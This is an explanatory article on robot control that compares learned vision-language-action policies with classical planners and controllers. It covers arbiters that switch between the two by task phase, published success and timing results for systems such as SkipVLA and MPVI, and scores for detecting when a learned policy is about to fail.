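# When a robot's learned policy should hand control to a classical controller

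## What are the two kinds of controller, and why would a robot need both?

A robot can get its movements from two kinds of software. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints into motor commands. It learns to do this mostly from recordings of people operating robots. A classical controller computes motion from an explicit goal and an explicit model of the robot and its surroundings, without any demonstrations. Classical controllers have run factory arms for decades, while VLA policies date from about 2023.

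Some robots now have both a learned policy and a classical controller, and they need a rule for deciding which one commands the motors at a given moment. That rule, or the module that applies it, is called the arbiter, and a transfer of command in either direction is called a handoff. How the arbiter should choose depends on what each controller can compute and where each one fails.

### What a VLA policy computes

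In robotics, a policy is anything that maps inputs (sensor data, robot state, instructions) to robot actions, according to the newsletter Construction Physics. Developers build a vision-language-action (VLA) policy by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on robot data.

A standard example of a learned policy is π0.5, from Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran it on two-armed mobile robots. It takes in camera images, the joint angles, the state of the grippers, torso and wheeled base, and a task such as "put away the dishes". Fifty times a second, it outputs 18 or 19 numbers that set target poses for the arms, grippers and torso, and a target velocity for the base.

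The training is imitation. Given demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, an observation $o_t$ and an instruction $\ell$, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the actions in the demonstrations become as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell) \right]$$

This formula has no term for collisions or force limits. If the resulting policy avoids the edge of the table, that is because the people in the recordings did.

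The subscript $t\!:\!t+H$ marks an action chunk, the short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs in one query. Large networks are too slow to query before every command. Chunks also make the motion more consistent over time and reduce compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025, *FAST*). How much of a chunk the robot executes before it takes a new image varies. π0.7, a model of about 5 billion parameters, outputs 50 steps and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on a 50 Hz robot (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, also outputs 50 steps, but in the paper's trials on real arms the robot finished the whole chunk first (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025, *SmolVLA*). At 30 commands a second, the rate in the paper's timing calculation, a whole chunk takes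 about 1.7 seconds. New images can't change the motion during that time, so if the object rolls away, the gripper will miss it.

VLA policies also differ in how they generate the numbers. A token-based policy produces actions as tokens, the way a language model produces words. Two early models, RT-2 and OpenVLA, turn each coordinate at each time step into one token by assigning its value to a bin, usually one of 256. *ActionPiece* (2026) contrasts this scheme with newer ones. For an arm with seven values per step, a chunk of 50 steps takes 350 tokens, which is slow because the network has to produce them one after another. Pertsch and colleagues also found that at high control rates, neighbouring tokens are so alike that a network can score well in training by copying the last one. Their method, FAST, avoids this by compressing the chunk first. A discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG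 images) rewrites each coordinate's course over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding removes the negligible waves, and a text-compression method packs the rest into far fewer tokens.

A flow policy skips the tokens. It starts from a chunk of random noise and moves all the values together, in a few steps, to a usable chunk. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, give the training rule: mix a demonstrated chunk $a$ with noise $\epsilon$,

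$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau a, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

and train the network to predict the velocity $a - \epsilon$ from the mixture, the images and the instruction. At run time the computer draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. Take a single joint value for which the right answer is 0.8 and the noise happens to be −0.2. The ideal velocity is 1.0, and five steps of 0.2 each carry the value from −0.2 to 0.8. π0.7 uses five such steps and π0.5 uses ten. Diffusion policies also remove noise step by step, with a somewhat different training target. Each step costs another pass through part of the network, which is why *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes to start from the robot's most recent actions in place of noise.

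Token-based and flow-based policies have partly merged. Both π0.5 and MolmoAct2 learn from tokens first, because training is faster that way, and then add a flow-based "action expert" that generates the motion at run time. The difference still matters for an arbiter, because a token-based policy assigns a probability to every token it emits, which provides something like a confidence value. A flow policy outputs a chunk of actions without a probability, and Ai and colleagues point out that even its training objective only approximates a bound on the likelihood.

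None of these models is obsolete yet. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes π0.5 as still a common base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release, and MolmoAct2 as increasingly popular.

### What a planner and a tracking controller compute

A classical motion planner needs a goal pose (where the gripper should end up, and at what angle), a map of the obstacles, and the robot's geometry (the shape of each link and the limits of each joint). It also needs the current joint angles, which the robot measures.

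A typical sampling-based planner first uses inverse kinematics to find joint angles that would put the gripper at the goal pose. It then draws random sets of joint angles, computes where each set would place every link of the arm, and discards any set in which a link would overlap an obstacle. It joins nearby remaining sets when the motion between them is also free of collisions, and stops once a chain of these motions connects the start to the goal. Smoothing and timing turn the chain into a trajectory. Trajectory optimisers instead start with a rough guess at the whole motion and adjust it to reduce a penalty for length, jerkiness and closeness to obstacles. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that current planners need microseconds to milliseconds to plan a motion.

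A planned path is guaranteed to avoid every obstacle in the map, a guarantee that no VLA policy offers. The path could still hit an object that isn't in the map, such as a wine glass that the depth camera didn't detect.

A trajectory is still only a list of positions, and motors need torques. The tracking controller closes that gap many times a second. In its simplest form, the proportional-derivative or PD controller, the torque on a joint is

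$$T = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q^{*} - \dot q),$$

where $q^{*}$ and $\dot q^{*}$ are the target angle and speed, $q$ and $\dot q$ the measured ones, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ fixed gains. If a joint lags its target by 0.02 radians, the speeds match and $K_p$ is 100 newton-metres per radian, the motor pushes with 2 newton-metres.

VLA policies depend on this layer as well. π0.5 sends its targets to simple PD controllers, with no trajectory planning or collision detection in between, according to Black and colleagues. The learned policy therefore already runs on top of a classical controller, but that controller isn't a safety layer, because it tracks a bad target as closely as a good one. A handoff usually replaces the source of the targets and leaves the tracking loop in place.

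### One task through each controller

Suppose the instruction is "put the red block in the box", with a cluttered table and an arm at rest.

The planner cannot begin, because the sentence contains no coordinates and the geometry doesn't identify which shape on the table is the red block, or specify that "in" means released above the opening and not pressed against the cardboard. Once someone supplies a pose above the block, the planner is excellent at moving the arm over the clutter quickly and without touching anything. The grasp is a problem again, because the planner's model treats contact as a collision to rule out, and a grasp consists of contact. Whether the block slips, tips or jams depends on friction and on a centimetre of error in the camera's estimate, and the geometric model includes neither. Engineers can write force controllers and grasping routines for a known block on a known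 table, and factories run on them, but they have to write new ones for an object as different as a sock.

A vision-language model can supply the missing goals. In VoxPoser and ReKep, two systems that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, the model outputs cost maps or spatial constraints, and an optimiser finds the motion. This deals with the meaning of the sentence, but Agrawal and colleagues think it doesn't solve the contact problem, because delicate contact is hard to write down as a cost.

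The VLA policy has the opposite profile. It accepts the sentence as it stands, and its training data contain thousands of grasps, including the small corrections people make when a block shifts under the fingers. But it can drift. A small error brings the arm to a position slightly off those in the demonstrations, the next prediction is a little worse, and so on. Farther along that road the situation is out of distribution, that is, unlike the situations in the training data. The term covers several things in practice. For Shukor and colleagues it means a Lego brick in positions absent from training, and for Black and colleagues it means whole categories of object. The instruction can fail to bite, too. Ai and colleagues observe that if the robots in the data always did the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on that data will often ignore the words and repeat the habit. If every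 demonstration with this table ended with the red block on a tray, the tray may be where the block goes. (Overcoming such habits was one of their aims with π0.7.)

Then there is speed. Agrawal and colleagues write the duration of a motion of $N$ steps as

$$\mathcal{T} = N\left(\Delta t_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{\Delta t_{\text{lat}}}{K}\right),$$

with $\Delta t_{\text{ctrl}}$ the time per step, $\Delta t_{\text{lat}}$ the wait for each chunk and $K$ the steps per chunk. Take 300 steps at 30 a second, chunks of 50, and assume half a second per query. The arm moves for 10 seconds and stands idle for another 3. When the network runs on a remote server, as with the models that Physical Intelligence began to offer through a beta interface in October 2026, the wait includes the trip over the network.

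Slowness is probably the easiest of these faults to fix. The SmolVLA software can request the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one, and the training of π0.7 simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the chunks join smoothly, though each chunk is then based on an older image. The lack of a guarantee looks harder to fix, since more demonstrations make collisions rarer but don't rule them out. Fang and colleagues, who build VLA policies themselves, judge that success rates on realistic tasks remain well below what dependable deployment requires, even after task-specific training. Writing from a control-theory perspective, Saxena (2025) argues in *Learning Generalizable Robot Skills for Dynamic and Interactive Tasks* that classical control can give strong guarantees but often has no information about what the objects are, while VLA policies capture the meaning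 of a scene but do not explicitly handle safety.

### Switching, blending and filtering

There is more than one way to put the two together. Write $u_L$ for the learned policy's command and $u_C$ for the classical controller's.

Under switching, the arbiter chooses either $u_L$ or $u_C$ for the robot to execute. Under blending, the robot executes a weighted mix, $u = \alpha u_L + (1-\alpha)u_C$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Blending smooths transitions when the two commands are similar, but when they differ more, the mix can be worse than either. For example, if the policy steers 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and the planner steers 10 centimetres to the right, an even mix sends the robot straight into it.

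Filtering keeps the learned policy in command and corrects it as little as possible:

$$u = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v - u_L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } v \text{ keeping the robot within its safety limits.}$$

If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards a shelf and the limit at that distance is 0.2, the filter reduces the speed towards the shelf to 0.2 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

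The main alternative to switching controllers is filtering the learned policy's commands. A filter interferes only when it must and lets the task continue, but it acts on physical limits alone, so it won't stop a policy that smoothly carries the blue block to the box by mistake. A fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the learned policy yields, can do more than trim a command. It can back the arm off, approach again from above, or stop and call a person. A filter can sometimes amount to a switch, though. If full braking is the only safe command left, the filter outputs full braking whatever the policy proposed, and the robot has in effect switched. The Simplex architecture, an older design, makes that switch explicit by having a simple trusted controller take over from a complex untrusted one when the system nears the limits of safe operation.

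### Grounds for a handoff

An arbiter can choose a controller based on the phase of the task, as SkipVLA does. A planner moves the arm to a point above a red block, and the VLA policy grasps it. When the gripper closes, control returns to the planner, which carries the block to a point above a box. The policy then places the block. The gripper closing triggers the switch back to the planner, without any estimate of confidence.

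The robot can also switch controllers based on a failure score, which it computes as it runs. The score is meant to rise when the learned policy is likely to fail, and the policy hands over control when the score crosses a threshold. Agrawal and colleagues describe MPVI as using a motion planner mainly for recovery. Once the policy has drifted out of distribution, the planner steers the robot back to familiar states. With the block, the planner might lift the gripper out of an odd angle and return it to a hover pose like those in the demonstrations, after which the policy tries again.

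The last ground for a handoff is danger. If a person reaches across the table for a cup while the arm is carrying the block, the arm must slow or stop, however well the policy is doing. What counts as danger can depend on more than geometry. In VLTSafe, a system in Saxena's thesis, a vision-language model picks out which safety constraints matter in the scene, and low-level policies trained to reach a target without violating such constraints move the robot. Those policies are also learned, so VLTSafe is a better example of responding to danger than of handing control to a classical controller.

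Doubt and danger can each occur without the other. With two red blocks on the table, a motionless arm may have a high failure score but pose no risk to anyone. When the hand is reaching for the cup, the score may be low despite the danger, because the grasp was perfect and the box is in its usual place. An arbiter that uses only one of the two quantities will miss cases that the other would reveal.

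A correct alarm also doesn't prevent anything by itself. Suppose the failure score updates only when the policy produces a new chunk, and the robot executes 25 steps at 50 Hz in between. The alarm can then come half a second late. In that time, a gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 15 centimetres, enough to knock the block off the table.

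## Can control be divided by the phase of the task, without any measure of confidence?

The simplest arbiter is a fixed rule: the planner moves the arm through free space, and the VLA policy takes over for anything that involves contact. This rule needs no failure score because it depends only on which part of the task the robot has reached. It works well for picking objects up and putting them down, at least in the published trials. But the robot still has to detect when one phase ends and the next begins. In the one system where researchers measured the effects of both this detection and the planner, detection mattered more.

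### SkipVLA's rule, step by step

SkipVLA starts with the planner in control, so it needs a goal pose before the robot can move. A segmentation network and a depth camera supply a 3D box around each object on the table. A small scoring network compares each box with the image and language features computed by the VLA policy's backbone, and the box with the highest score becomes the target. The goal is a hover pose directly above the target, with the gripper pointing down.

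Agrawal and colleagues had to train only the scoring network, and they got its labels from the existing demonstrations. Whenever the gripper opened or closed in a recording, they labeled the box nearest to it as the target for all the frames leading up to that moment. For the simulated tasks, they used 650 demonstrations, 50 for each of 13 tasks.

The arbiter itself fits in three lines. Let $I_s = 1$ mean that the planner commands the arm at step $s$, and $I_s = 0$ that the VLA policy does. Let $g_s$ be the state of the gripper (open or closed), $d_s$ the distance between the gripper's pose and the hover pose, and $\epsilon_d$ a fixed tolerance:

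$$I_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{when the gripper has just changed state } (g_s \neq g_{s-1}),\\ 0 & \text{when the planner was in command and } d_s < \epsilon_d,\\ I_{s-1} & \text{in all other cases.}\end{cases}$$

With the red block and the box, $I$ stays at 1 until the gripper is within $\epsilon_d$ of the hover pose above the block, then drops to 0 for the grasp. Closing the gripper changes $g$ and sets $I$ back to 1. The scoring network then runs again and selects the box, and $I$ drops to 0 again above the box for the release.

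In one simulated run of this kind, which lasted 6.8 seconds, the planner was in control 54% of the time and the scoring network ran only twice. The arbiter itself reads only joint angles and the state of the gripper. It has no access to the policy's outputs, so it does not assess whether the grasp is going well.

### Success rates with and without the planner

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on a real six-joint arm. They ran each simulated task 50 times and each real one 20 times. In simulation they tried two planners, VAMP and cuRoboV2, and the ranges below cover the results from both.

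| Tasks | Learned policy | Successes alone | Successes with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object (10 tasks) | π0.5 | 495 of 500 | 495–496 of 500 |
| LIBERO-Object (10 tasks) | SmolVLA | 195 of 500 | 385–410 of 500 |
| LIBERO-10 (3 longer tasks) | π0.5 | 142 of 150 | 142–143 of 150 |
| LIBERO-10 (3 longer tasks) | SmolVLA | 8 of 150 | 37–44 of 150 |
| Real arm: one block in a box | π0.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
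| Real arm: one block in a box | MolmoAct2 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Real arm: two blocks in a box | π0.5 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Real arm: two blocks in a box | MolmoAct2 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Real arm: stack three blocks | π0.5 | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Real arm: stack three blocks | MolmoAct2 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The strong policy, π0.5, stayed at 99% on LIBERO-Object, where it had almost no room to improve. The weak one, SmolVLA, rose from 39% to between 77% and 82%. The real-arm differences are all either zero or in the same direction, but two or three extra successes in 20 runs could easily be luck.

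The original purpose was speed, and the results there are clearer. On the real arm, MolmoAct2 took an average of 46.6 seconds to put one block in the box without the planner and 18.8 seconds with it. Averaged over the three real tasks, the planner cut the time by 46% for MolmoAct2 and 31% for π0.5. These averages count only successful runs. On the longer simulated tasks, however, π0.5 was slower with cuRoboV2 (17.8 seconds) than alone (15.7 seconds).

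SmolVLA's jump also starts from 39%, which is low for that model. *GeoBridge-VLA* (2026) gives SmolVLA 65.6% on the same suite, and *RetoVLA* (2025) gives it 70.8%. Shukor and colleagues, who built the model, measured 70% when the robot executed all 50 steps of each action chunk before taking new images, and 94% when it executed 10 or fewer. The training and test settings differ between these groups, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, taking new images more often might also have produced the improvement to about 80% that SmolVLA showed with the planner.

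### Why a planner might make the policy more reliable

Agrawal and colleagues set out to save time, and they explain the higher success rates by compounding error, for which imitation-learning theory has a bound. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while the robot is in a familiar state. In the worst case, one mistake puts the robot in unfamiliar territory and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T - t + 1$ bad steps, and the expected total is at most

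$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

The error bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 300 steps, the bound is 45 bad steps. If a planner takes over a little more than half the motion, the policy runs for about 140 steps, and the bound falls to 9.8. If the planner also interrupts the policy halfway through those steps and returns the arm to a familiar state, the policy runs twice for 70 steps, and the total bound falls to 4.9.

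SkipVLA uses both effects. The policy runs in short stretches, and the hover pose resembles the positions from which the human demonstrators began to grasp. The policy has no part in the approach, so an error there can't carry over into the grasp.

This account is plausible, but the trials don't isolate it. The bound describes a policy that never recovers from a mistake, and VLA policies sometimes do recover. On the longer simulated tasks, π0.5 failed 8 times in 150 without a planner and 7 or 8 times with one, so shorter stretches didn't remove the cause of those failures. SmolVLA's gain may also have another cause. The scoring network learned from the demonstrations which object each phase involves, and it receives depth data that the policy doesn't. If SmolVLA often reached for the wrong object, or for a spot beside the right one, moving the arm directly above the correct object would fix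 that even if the $T^2$ term played no part. A trial in which the policy moved the arm to the same hover poses would help to separate the two explanations.

Either way, the planner reduces failures here without detecting any. It gives the policy fewer chances to go wrong, whether or not the run was going well.

### From a tabletop to a house

The same division works for a robot on wheels, with driving in place of free-space arm motion. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (Choe, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called MPVI on 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household chores. In one task, the robot must find a trash can, hold it in one hand and put soda cans from several places into it. These tasks are hard for end-to-end policies. The best entry in a 2025 competition on the same 50 tasks completed 12.4% of its runs,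 even though the organisers had released 1,200 hours of human demonstrations.

In MPVI, a language model splits the instruction into subtasks and labels each as navigation or manipulation. For navigation, a classical planner finds a path on a map and a tracking controller follows it, with the arms held still. If the target object's location is unknown, the robot drives to the room mentioned in the subtask and explores until an object detector finds the object. Once the robot is within a fixed distance of the target, the VLA policy controls its whole body. That policy is a version of π0.5 trained by the competition's second-placed team, and Choe and colleagues used it without further training. They compared MPVI with the same policy running alone, ten times per task.

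Their measure is the Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end of a run. Averaged over the 50 tasks, it rose from about 0.08 for the policy alone to about 0.17 for MPVI. That is a 113% increase, but the robot still met only about one-sixth of the goal conditions.

Scores rose on 31 tasks, stayed the same on 16 and fell on 3. The policy alone had scored zero on 22 of the 31 tasks that improved. Both systems scored zero on 15 of the 16 unchanged tasks, and Choe and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of dexterity. For instance, neither system could attach a camera to a tripod, and driving the robot to the tripod more reliably doesn't help with that.

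Scores fell on three tasks, from 0.80 to 0.56 for moving boxes to storage, from 0.30 to zero for loading the car, and from 0.20 to 0.15 for setting up a coffee station. Choe and colleagues attribute the losses to the planner taking over where the policy drove better, for example in narrow doorways while the robot was carrying something. That fits the first two tasks, which involve carrying things from place to place. The third loss may be noise, since each score rests on ten runs. In a separate test, the robot's score on a fire-laying task fell from 0.20 to 0.14 when it was told exactly where the objects were. There is no obvious reason for better information to lower the score, so differences of this size are probably noise.

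When the policy alone made the same progress as MPVI, it was nearly as efficient. In 20 pairs of runs with equal Q-scores, MPVI drove only 4.5% less distance and took 9.8% less time. So the planner's advantage lies mostly in runs that would otherwise have stalled. In one run, the policy spent most of the episode searching for a trash can that was out of view. In another, it put down the first mousetraps and then stopped long before the time limit.

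Part of MPVI's improvement comes from advantages that the policy alone lacks. MPVI receives its exact position and a map of the house with labelled rooms, and Choe and colleagues tuned the language model on human-written plans from the benchmark's training data.

### Detecting the end of a phase

Choe and colleagues also removed parts of MPVI one at a time, on 12 of the 50 tasks. The average Q-scores over those 12 tasks are:

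| Version | Average Q-score |
|---|---|
| VLA policy alone | 0.14 |
| MPVI with periodic checks in place of the gripper trigger | 0.16 |
| MPVI with the VLA policy driving in place of the planner | 0.20 |
| Full MPVI | 0.29 |
| Full MPVI, told the true object positions | 0.34 |

Splitting the task into ordered subtasks raises the score from 0.14 to 0.20 with the VLA policy still controlling the robot throughout. Adding the planner raises it to 0.29. Providing true object positions raises it slightly more, mainly on tasks in large outdoor scenes, such as hiding Easter eggs in a garden, so finding objects wasn't the main obstacle in most tasks.

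The largest drop came from changing when MPVI checks whether a manipulation subtask is finished, with the planner left in place. For each check, MPVI shows a camera image to a vision-language model and asks whether, say, the can is in the trash. It normally does this only after a physical trigger, such as the gripper closing and then holding at a width above zero, which means that something is between the fingers. When Choe and colleagues replaced the trigger with a check every ten seconds, nearly all of MPVI's benefit disappeared.

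For example, in one run the robot was supposed to pick up the trash can. At a timed check at frame 900, the can was visible in the head camera and the model classified the subtask as complete, although the gripper hadn't closed. The robot then drove to the next location without the can, and every later subtask failed too. With the trigger, the check came at frame 1020, after the gripper had closed on the can. The opposite error also occurs. If the model keeps classifying a finished subtask as incomplete, the planner never gets control back and MPVI runs only the policy.

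Each query can return a wrong answer, so making fewer queries at better moments reduces wrong handoffs. Choe and colleagues cut the number of queries further by checking only the last manipulation subtask before the robot has to drive somewhere. They also word the criterion as a state ("the can is in the trash") rather than an action ("the robot placed the can"), because a single image can show a state.

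SkipVLA has no second check of this kind. The planner takes over as soon as the gripper changes state, whether or not a block is between the fingers. If the gripper closes on air, the arm may well travel to the box with the gripper empty. The scoring network could in principle select the block again, since it receives a new image, but in its training data a closed gripper was nearly always on its way to a container.

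In *LiLo-VLA*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to check the result of each skill when the robot can also try again. LiLo-VLA divides the work almost as SkipVLA does. A planner brings the gripper to a pose near the object, and a VLA policy performs one short skill, such as a pick or a place. The system then checks the result, counting a pick as a success only if the object has risen by at least 3 centimetres. After a failed pick, the planner returns the arm to the starting pose above the object's new position, and the policy tries again. After a failed place, the system treats the object as dropped and goes back to the last pick.

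On 21 simulated tasks of 3 to 16 skills, with ten runs each, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 69% of runs on average. Without the check and the retries, it succeeded in 8%. The size of that drop is less surprising given how failures compound over a chain of skills. Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.80 for single skills. If skills fail independently, a chain of 4 succeeds with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$ and a chain of 16 with probability $0.8^{16} = 0.03$. One retry per skill raises the success rate for each skill from 0.80 to $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, and the probabilities for the two chains to 0.85 and 0.52.

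π0.5 scored 28% on these tasks, 41 points below LiLo-VLA, but the gap has several causes. When the skills came in the order used in its training, π0.5 did as well as LiLo-VLA (83% against 78%). When the order was new, it scored zero, often because it repeated the old sequence despite the changed instruction. LiLo-VLA follows an explicit list of skills, so it can't make that mistake, with or without a planner. The longest tasks give a fairer comparison, because there π0.5 also received its instructions one skill at a time. It finished none of them, while LiLo-VLA finished 44%.

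Yang and colleagues also removed the planner, and success fell to zero on every task. Their conclusion that an explicit planner is a structural prerequisite for such chains seems too strong. Their policy had trained only on skills that begin close to the object, and its only camera was on the wrist, so it had little chance of finding its way across the table. MPVI's policy had trained on whole tasks, including the driving, and when it did the driving itself it scored about two-thirds as high as the full MPVI system.

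In simulation, the check used the objects' true positions from the simulator. On the real robot, a person judged whether each skill had succeeded, because objects blocked the cameras' view too often. The real robot's 85% success rate, over eight tasks with five runs each, was therefore measured with a person doing the check.

### Where the rule stops working

Agrawal and colleagues restrict SkipVLA to pick-and-place tasks because its rule assumes that every contact phase ends with the gripper opening or closing. They also chose only simulated tasks that a grasp from straight above can solve. Many ordinary tasks don't meet these conditions. *DiMaS* (2026) describes LIBERO's Goal suite as including articulated objects, which have hinges or slides. One of the suite's tasks involves the middle drawer of a cabinet and contains no grasp, so *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) counts the first contact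 with the drawer as the moment the robot has reached its target. Under SkipVLA's rule, the planner would bring the arm to the cabinet and hand control to the policy, which would keep it for the rest of the run because $g$ would never change. This is fine if the drawer is the whole task, but if a bowl has to go into the drawer afterwards, the planner isn't available to move the arm to the bowl.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried switching when an object's height changes by more than a set amount, instead of using the gripper as the trigger, and this performed about as well (498 of 500 for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object and 395 of 500 for SmolVLA). A drawer slides horizontally, so height won't help there either. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses a more general trigger. Its controller changes phase when the robot gains or loses a contact that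 restricts its motion. Door handles must turn by different angles before the door opens, but the phase change doesn't depend on knowing the angle. A rule for drawers and handles could use such events, though someone still has to specify which event ends which phase. Agrawal and colleagues would prefer to learn the phase boundaries from data.

MPVI's planner also needs a map before it starts, so it cannot work in a house the robot has never visited. *AnywhereVLA* (Gubernatorov, Voronov and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Its robot builds a map with a laser scanner and cameras, explores until it detects the object, parks at the edge of the table and hands control to SmolVLA for the grasp. It succeeded in 46% of 50 real runs in unfamiliar university spaces with people around.

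The success rates of the separate modules explain that figure almost exactly. Mapping worked every time, exploration in 75% of cases, navigation in 90%, object detection in 85% and the VLA policy in 80%, and

$$1.00 \times 0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.46.$$

Exploration, on the classical side of the handoff, was the weakest module and failed mostly in corridors and tight, cluttered spaces. The policy failed mainly by letting bottles slip out of the gripper. Gubernatorov and colleagues didn't test an end-to-end policy, so the 46% success rate is evidence that the arrangement works in unmapped rooms, but not that it beats an end-to-end policy. They did find that the planner can't compensate for a poor policy. Without fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations from their own arm, the whole system succeeded in only 10% of runs.

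Even with a better map or trigger, the arbiter would do nothing between two phase boundaries. Suppose the VLA policy takes over above the red block and drifts sideways with its gripper open. Because the gripper's state hasn't changed, SkipVLA's rule leaves the policy in control until the run times out. MPVI also waits for a time limit, then marks the subtask as failed and goes on to the next one. The same gap has the opposite effect in narrow doorways, where the planner takes control even when the policy is doing well. As future work, Choe and colleagues want to replace the fixed boundaries between driving and manipulation by having the planner step in when the robot departs from the states in the demonstrations or when a failure detector fires.

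## How can a robot tell that its learned policy is about to fail?

The robot needs a failure score if a planner is to take over between two phase boundaries. Researchers have built such scores from the policy's actions, its network's internal features, and the output of a separate model. Each kind misses some failures. In one test on a real robot arm, the best score was only somewhat better than chance on new tasks.

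Researchers often evaluate a failure score by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect failure score has a ROC-AUC of 100%, and a random one has 50%. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't measure how early the score rises.

### Scores from the policy's actions

The cheapest failure score takes the probabilities $p_i$ that a token-based policy gives its action tokens and looks for the least likely token:

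$$s = \max_i\,(-\log p_i).$$

A token with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one with probability 0.2 contributes 1.61. A variant uses the entropy, $H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over many possible values $v$ of the token. Both add almost no computation, because the network computes the probabilities anyway, but neither works for flow policies.

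Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFE* that these scores barely work as the confidence value that an arbiter needs. On a real arm doing tasks that the detectors hadn't been tuned on, four versions got between 46% and 54%. This is probably because a token's probability measures how predictable the next number is, whether or not the motion will succeed. In most of the OpenVLA failures that they saw in simulation, the arm froze or shook around one posture, and the next command for a frozen arm is easy to predict.

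Another score comes from asking the policy the same question several times. The robot draws $K$ action chunks $A^1,\dots,A^K$ from the same images and adds up the variances of all the numbers in them:

$$s = \operatorname{trace}\big(\operatorname{Cov}(A^1,\dots,A^K)\big).$$

This also works for flow policies, since each chunk starts from fresh noise. However, drawing ten chunks instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.5 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2 on the graphics card that Gu and colleagues used.

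A policy's samples can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that in every demonstration the red block stood 30 centimetres from the robot's base, and today it stands at 36. A policy that has learned to reach to 30 centimetres regardless of the block's position may propose grasps at 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 centimetres. Their variance is only 0.02 square centimetres, but all five miss the block. Samples can also disagree when nothing is wrong. Suppose the robot faces a long block at 30 centimetres that it can grip near either end, and three samples aim at 27 centimetres and two at 33. All five grasps would work, but their variance is 8.64 square centimetres, over 400 times higher than in the first case.

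A third method compares each chunk with the one before it. If a policy plans 50 steps and the robot executes 25, the next chunk covers the remaining 25 again, and a failing policy often changes its plan for those steps. Sentinel, a monitor from Agia, Sinha and colleagues, introduced a version called STAC, which samples many chunks at each query and measures the statistical distance between consecutive sets where they overlap. The original used 256 samples, according to Gu and colleagues. That is feasible for a small diffusion policy but hardly for a VLA policy with billions of parameters.

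Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, get by with the single chunk that the robot computes anyway. Let $a^t$ be the chunk from query $t$, with $H$ steps of which the robot executes $R$, and let $d$ run over the $D = 3$ coordinates of the gripper's position. Their score is

$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{D\,(H-R)}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{t-1}_{R+i,d}-a^{t}_{i,d}\big|,$$

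where $v_d$ is the distance that the new chunk covers along coordinate $d$ in the overlap, with a lower limit so that noise doesn't inflate the score of a nearly motionless arm. Dividing by $v_d$ makes a mismatch count for more in slow, precise motion. If the old chunk had the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 centimetres over the next three steps and the new one has it at 13, 14 and 15, the mismatch is 3, the distance covered is 2, and that coordinate contributes 1.5 before averaging over the three coordinates.

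Successful policies also change their plans sometimes, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score, $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t$. The smoothing delays the alarm. If $\hat s_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, $s_t$ passes 0.5 only at the seventh query. With half a second between queries, that is three seconds after the jump.

The comparison cannot reveal an error that the policy repeats consistently, such as reaching for 30 centimetres in every chunk. It also requires consecutive chunks to overlap. When SmolVLA finishes all 50 steps before taking new images, as it did in the real-arm trials of Shukor and colleagues, the chunks do not overlap and cannot be compared.

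### Scores from inside the network

Just before a VLA policy outputs an action, its last hidden layer produces a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. Images and instructions like those in the training data tend to produce features in the same region, so the distance between a new input's features and that region can serve as a failure score.

Ordinary distance is a poor choice, because some features vary a lot in normal operation and others hardly at all. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector over the training data and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, the squared distance of a new vector $f$ is

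$$d^2(f) = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu).$$

If two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 100, a deviation of 5 in the first gives $d^2 = 25/1 = 25$, while the same deviation in the second gives $25/100 = 0.25$. When features are correlated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ also increases the distance for combinations of values that rarely occur together.

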